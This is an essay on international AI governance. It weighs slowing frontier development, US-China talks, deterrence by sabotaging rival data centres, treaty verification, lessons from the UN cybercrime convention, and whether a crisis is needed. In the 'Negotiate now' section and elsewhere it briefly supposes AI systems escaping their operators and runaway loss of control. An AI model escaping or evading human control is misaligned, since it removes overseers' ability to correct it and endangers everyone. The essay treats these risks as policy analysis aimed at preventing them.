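Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. If American developers gained one year by working at half speed, the United States would have to slow China by about a fifth to stay ahead if its lead is seven months, and by more than a third if it is three. Chip controls might do that, but China could instead agree to slow down. The calculation slightly overstates how much the United States would have to do, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would also slow down if new ones came out less often. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to stop developers from copying models through unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs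 of a better one.

It is also unclear whether the leader would use its lead to improve safety. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan himself says that an advantage in computing power provides time rather than safety. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading also pushes its competitors to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. These are reasons to put governments in charge of any slowdown, but they do not show that a slowdown is a bad idea.

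The hardest step is striking the bargain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If Chinese leaders expect a stronger America to dictate terms later, they have good reason to hurry now. If the United States did get that far ahead, China would have to trust it not to change the terms afterwards.

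### Negotiate now

An AI system that escapes its operators would be as dangerous to a dictator as to a president. On this view, democracies should negotiate at once, because both sides have the same problem and a larger American lead would not solve it.

Scientists from both countries hold this view. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, met Chinese colleagues in Shanghai, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao. In a joint statement, they called on governments to set verifiable red lines that AI must not cross. Chinese officials have been vaguer. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without reliable brakes.

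In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues for an immediate slowdown to give governments time to set up checks for secret development, independent tests of dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* replies to Amodei that if the risks are as large as he says, governance cannot be limited to a coalition of democracies.

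An agreement to prevent AI accidents does not require trust or shared values. Each government only has to fear an accident and be able to see whether the other is taking precautions. Rulers would also not have to stop surveilling their own people, which makes agreement easier but lets that abuse continue.

But rulers may not fear an AI accident enough. The commentator Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why a government that routinely censors video games in the name of public morals has not tried to slow AI. Buchanan told GZERO Media that China may be dangerously overconfident that it can control the technology. Trump does not seem very frightened either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, contrasts a "fearful industry" with "fearless governments", after Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and Chinese state media attacked it.

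China's failure to slow its AI development is only moderate evidence that its leaders are unworried about the risks. As in the race game, a government that expects its rival to rush would probably keep going even if it were afraid. Talks could help to show whether China's leaders are indifferent or distrustful, because only a distrustful government would slow down once it could check what its rival was doing.

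There are not yet good ways to verify compliance with an AI treaty, which is a reason to start with something smaller. The Institute for Progress suggests that American and Chinese officials use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities, and to prepare verification methods in case they later want a binding deal.

### Deter instead of agreeing

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that governments can restrain each other without making commitments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reasoned that if one government seemed about to gain decisive control of AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying, then quietly damage training runs, launch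 cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation, because data centres are hard to defend.

The paper warned that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence would invite sabotage, but Wang had sounded quite different six weeks earlier. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the day after attending Trump's inauguration he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". The two positions are consistent if winning only means staying competitive, but officials in Beijing would have trouble telling whether the United States meant that or a monopoly.

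Deterrence is appealing because it depends little on a rival's honesty. It could restrain a personalist ruler who breaks every treaty, as long as he believes that others can and will wreck his project.

The others, however, have to decide when to attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability b that its rival's project is a bid for dominance. It would suffer a harm H if such a bid succeeded, and attacking has a cost C, including the danger of war. If an attack always works, the government attacks when:

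b × H > C

With invented values of H = 10 and C = 4, it attacks once b passes 40%. It would then bomb an ordinary project if b was 50% and ignore a real bid if b was 30%. To avoid such mistakes, it would need to know what the rival's chips were training, which inspectors would also want to know. A bad guess would also be far more dangerous than an inspector's false alarm. Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear, keeping data centres away from cities and using some inspection, so their version of deterrence starts to resemble an agreement.

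Deterrence does even less to prevent accidents. If both governments develop AI at the same pace, neither may ever look close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, and both could keep taking too few safety precautions.

### Distrust treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025) oppose binding agreements altogether in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, written for Lawfare, an American site on national security law. They argue that governments cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They also argue that if the United States limited itself, others would catch up or overtake it. They still call dialogue wise.

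McBride and Thierer also argue that AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whose parts are rare, bulky or expensive. Checking a model could require access to its code and data, which no company or government would want to give. Even the first AI safety institutes, which worked with companies in friendly countries, struggled to get early access to new models. They add that people in a single country cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, so rival governments are even less likely to.

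McBride and Thierer's best point is that cheating is harder to hide in the United States than in China, so the same terms could bind the United States more tightly. But "never" is too strong, since Soviet officials let American inspectors watch them destroy missiles under the INF Treaty. McBride and Thierer also cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI as a sign of its attitude, but the United States refused to sign a similar declaration in 2026.

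A limit on computing power poses less of an access problem, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to check. Such a limit also avoids any argument about what "safe" means.

McBride and Thierer rely on two other premises that look weaker than they did in January 2025. They called fears about AI and weapons of mass destruction overblown, but several AI companies have since added safeguards against biological weapons. They also treat American leadership as the way to make AI safe, though it does not protect against an accident in an American laboratory.

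### Could an agreement strengthen bad rulers?

Even an agreement that everyone keeps could harm people living under the governments that sign it, for instance if negotiating makes a repressive ruler look respectable. Critics made this objection to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Western governments in effect accepted the post-war borders of eastern Europe and the Soviet Union promised to respect human rights. Soviet dissidents formed a group to monitor that promise, but by 1982 the police had jailed or exiled most of its members. Yet dissidents elsewhere, such as those behind Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia, used the text for years to embarrass their rulers. A narrow technical deal on AI would contain no comparable promise for dissidents to quote. It would probably add little to Xi Jinping's standing either, since he already meets foreign leaders regularly to discuss trade.

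An agreement could also keep control of AI in a few hands. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, so a treaty that froze those shares would leave two governments overseeing about nine-tenths of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly preserved the position of the five recognised nuclear powers, but most countries can do without nuclear weapons more easily than without AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it used as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. Concentration could also make misuse easier at home, because if only a few licensed companies may train frontier models, a leader who wants to control AI has fewer companies to bring under his influence.

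The most practical danger is that an agreement might hand rulers tools for surveillance. A recent UN treaty offers a way to examine it.

### The UN cybercrime convention

Russia pushed for a new UN convention on cybercrime, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on one, with the United States opposed. Five years later the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. About 70 countries and the European Union signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

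The convention makes members outlaw offences such as hacking, online fraud and sharing images of child abuse. Members must also give their police powers to search computers and collect data in real time, and must be able to help one another gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime". The convention defines this as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and each country writes its own criminal law. In Vietnam, spreading propaganda against the state normally carries 5 to 12 years in prison, so Vietnamese police could use the convention to request a blogger's messages from another member.

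Human rights groups and many technology companies opposed the text for this reason. Its supporters reply that a member may refuse a request if the act is not a crime in its own country, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the aim is to punish someone for political opinions. Under another clause, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of free expression or other rights. Iran tried to delete that clause in August 2024 and lost by 102 votes to 23. Supporters also point out that poorer countries need foreign evidence to catch fraudsters, and that the older European convention on cybercrime left many of them out. Biden administration officials argued that joining the consensus would give the United States more influence over how governments applied the text.

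These safeguards work only when the government that holds the evidence wants to use them. A blogger whose messages are stored on a German server is fairly safe, but if they are stored in Russia, Russian officials decide whether to refuse the request. Those officials could have helped Vietnam without a treaty, so the convention may change little in that case except by making the request look routine. Its requirement that countries strengthen their own police powers may matter more, because no foreign government has to approve their use. The convention is too new for anyone to know how often any of this will happen.

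An agreement on AI could go wrong in the same way if it required governments to prevent "harmful" or "unsafe" AI and let each define the term. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". China could count censorship under those rules as compliance with the treaty, and even ask other members to help. A limit on the computing power used in training would leave much less room for this, as would an incident channel that covers break-ins by AI agents but not what people write with AI. Inspectors' data could still leak to the police, so the agreement would need to specify who may see it and for what purpose.

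### Four designs

Each of these designs answers some of the worries at a price.

| Design | Worry it addresses | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow agreement on shared dangers | Rulers stretch vague terms | Protection for people at home |
| Coalition of democracies, open to later members | Governments that cheat help to write the rules | China's participation, at least at first |
| Human-rights conditions | An agreement rewards repression | Probably any early deal with China |
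| Checks on every signatory's own use | Governments judge rivals but not themselves | Any government that refuses scrutiny, perhaps including the United States |

A narrow agreement would cover things both sides want to avoid, such as runaway AI research or accidental attacks on hospitals. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* suggests a layered system instead of one large treaty. National laws would bind companies, shared thresholds would trigger tests before release, and only the most capable systems would face international verification based on computing power. The article points out that UN experts began discussing conduct in cyberspace in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. Talks on AI cannot take that long, so the narrow parts would have to start before the rest is agreed.

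A coalition of democracies could move faster and ask more of its members, even requiring them to limit their own police. But a coalition that governs only Western companies cannot stop Chinese companies from giving away powerful models, which developers use across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a looser group of 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, which called for controls on frontier models. The group includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House does not count as democracies. Neither China nor the United States signed, so the group has little control over the companies that build the leading systems, despite its wide political support.

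Rules set by a club of countries can also become tools for repression. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 launched in 1989, first set standards against money laundering and later added standards against terrorist financing. China joined in 2007. The task force has since acknowledged that some governments have misused its standards to restrict charities and campaign groups. A coalition founded by democracies would therefore need to control how later members used its rules.

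Human-rights conditions on international agreements have a mixed record. In the mid-1970s the US Congress tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to freedom of emigration. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration, which had already begun to fall, was well below its 1973 level that year, but it reached a new peak in 1979. Similar conditions on an AI deal would probably have less effect, because China would see them as a threat to the ruling party. They might work better attached to something a government wants but can do without, such as advanced chips for its universities, than to an agreement that prevents disasters. A democracy that rejected such an agreement over human rights would also lose its own protection against accidents that could harm both sides.

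Checks on every signatory would at least end the assumption that only authoritarian governments misuse AI. Signatories could publish a list of the AI systems their police and armies use, let outsiders audit the ones that identify people, and give anyone wrongly flagged a way to appeal. A suspicious government might accept this more readily than criticism from Washington. But the states that most need checks can leave. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for a protester whom Moscow police had tracked down with facial recognition, but by then the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, and Russia had stopped carrying out the court's judgments. Governments also tend to exempt their armies and spies from such checks, as they did in the Council's AI convention.

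Democracies could make a narrow deal with China about loss of control of AI while holding one another to stricter rules at home. The deal would then not need conditions that might make it fail. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* recommends a similar division, in which rival leaders talk regularly while Washington and its allies organise around shared values. This approach requires democracies to accept that China will go on persecuting people with AI, and to keep objecting even when objecting is inconvenient for the treaty.

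### Will it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The history of arms control gives some reason to doubt that a crisis would lead to progress, since some crises made governments more cautious but others sped up the arms race.

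Chernobyl is a better guide to AI than most weapons crises because it was an accident in a civilian technology. Five months after the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments including the Soviet Union adopted a convention that required them to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. The accident did much less to make governments accept outside control. A treaty on the safety of the power stations themselves took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no compulsory inspections.

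Covid was a far larger shock, and it mostly produced blame. China resisted an open inquiry into where the virus came from. The World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, after the United States had left the talks.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* is more hopeful, and points out that governments swiftly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But the agency's founders were oil-importing countries that wanted to protect themselves from the next embargo, and they did not have to reach a deal with the countries that had imposed the last one. A frightening AI accident could easily bring allies together in the same way without bringing rivals any closer, especially if one rival's system had harmed the other.

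The events of 2026 suggest that even a minor AI incident can help bring about a limited agreement. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet it helped to change Amodei's mind. Within about ten weeks, China and the United States had agreed to set up an incident channel, though Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed both governments. Chatham House could fairly answer that a channel between two countries falls far short of global governance. But if its claim is right, governments would have to hope for an accident that frightens them but that they can recover from, and nobody can ensure that it would happen before a worse one.

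Governments can prepare for a serious AI incident. After Chernobyl, negotiators could work through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had staff, members and guidelines on reporting accidents. AI has no such body, and neither China nor the United States has published even a definition of a serious incident. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its presidency of the G20 to secure global guardrails against loss of control, but only if China and the United States support them. A draft definition, a reporting form and a contact list would require much less of those two governments than a treaty would, and officials could finish them before an incident.
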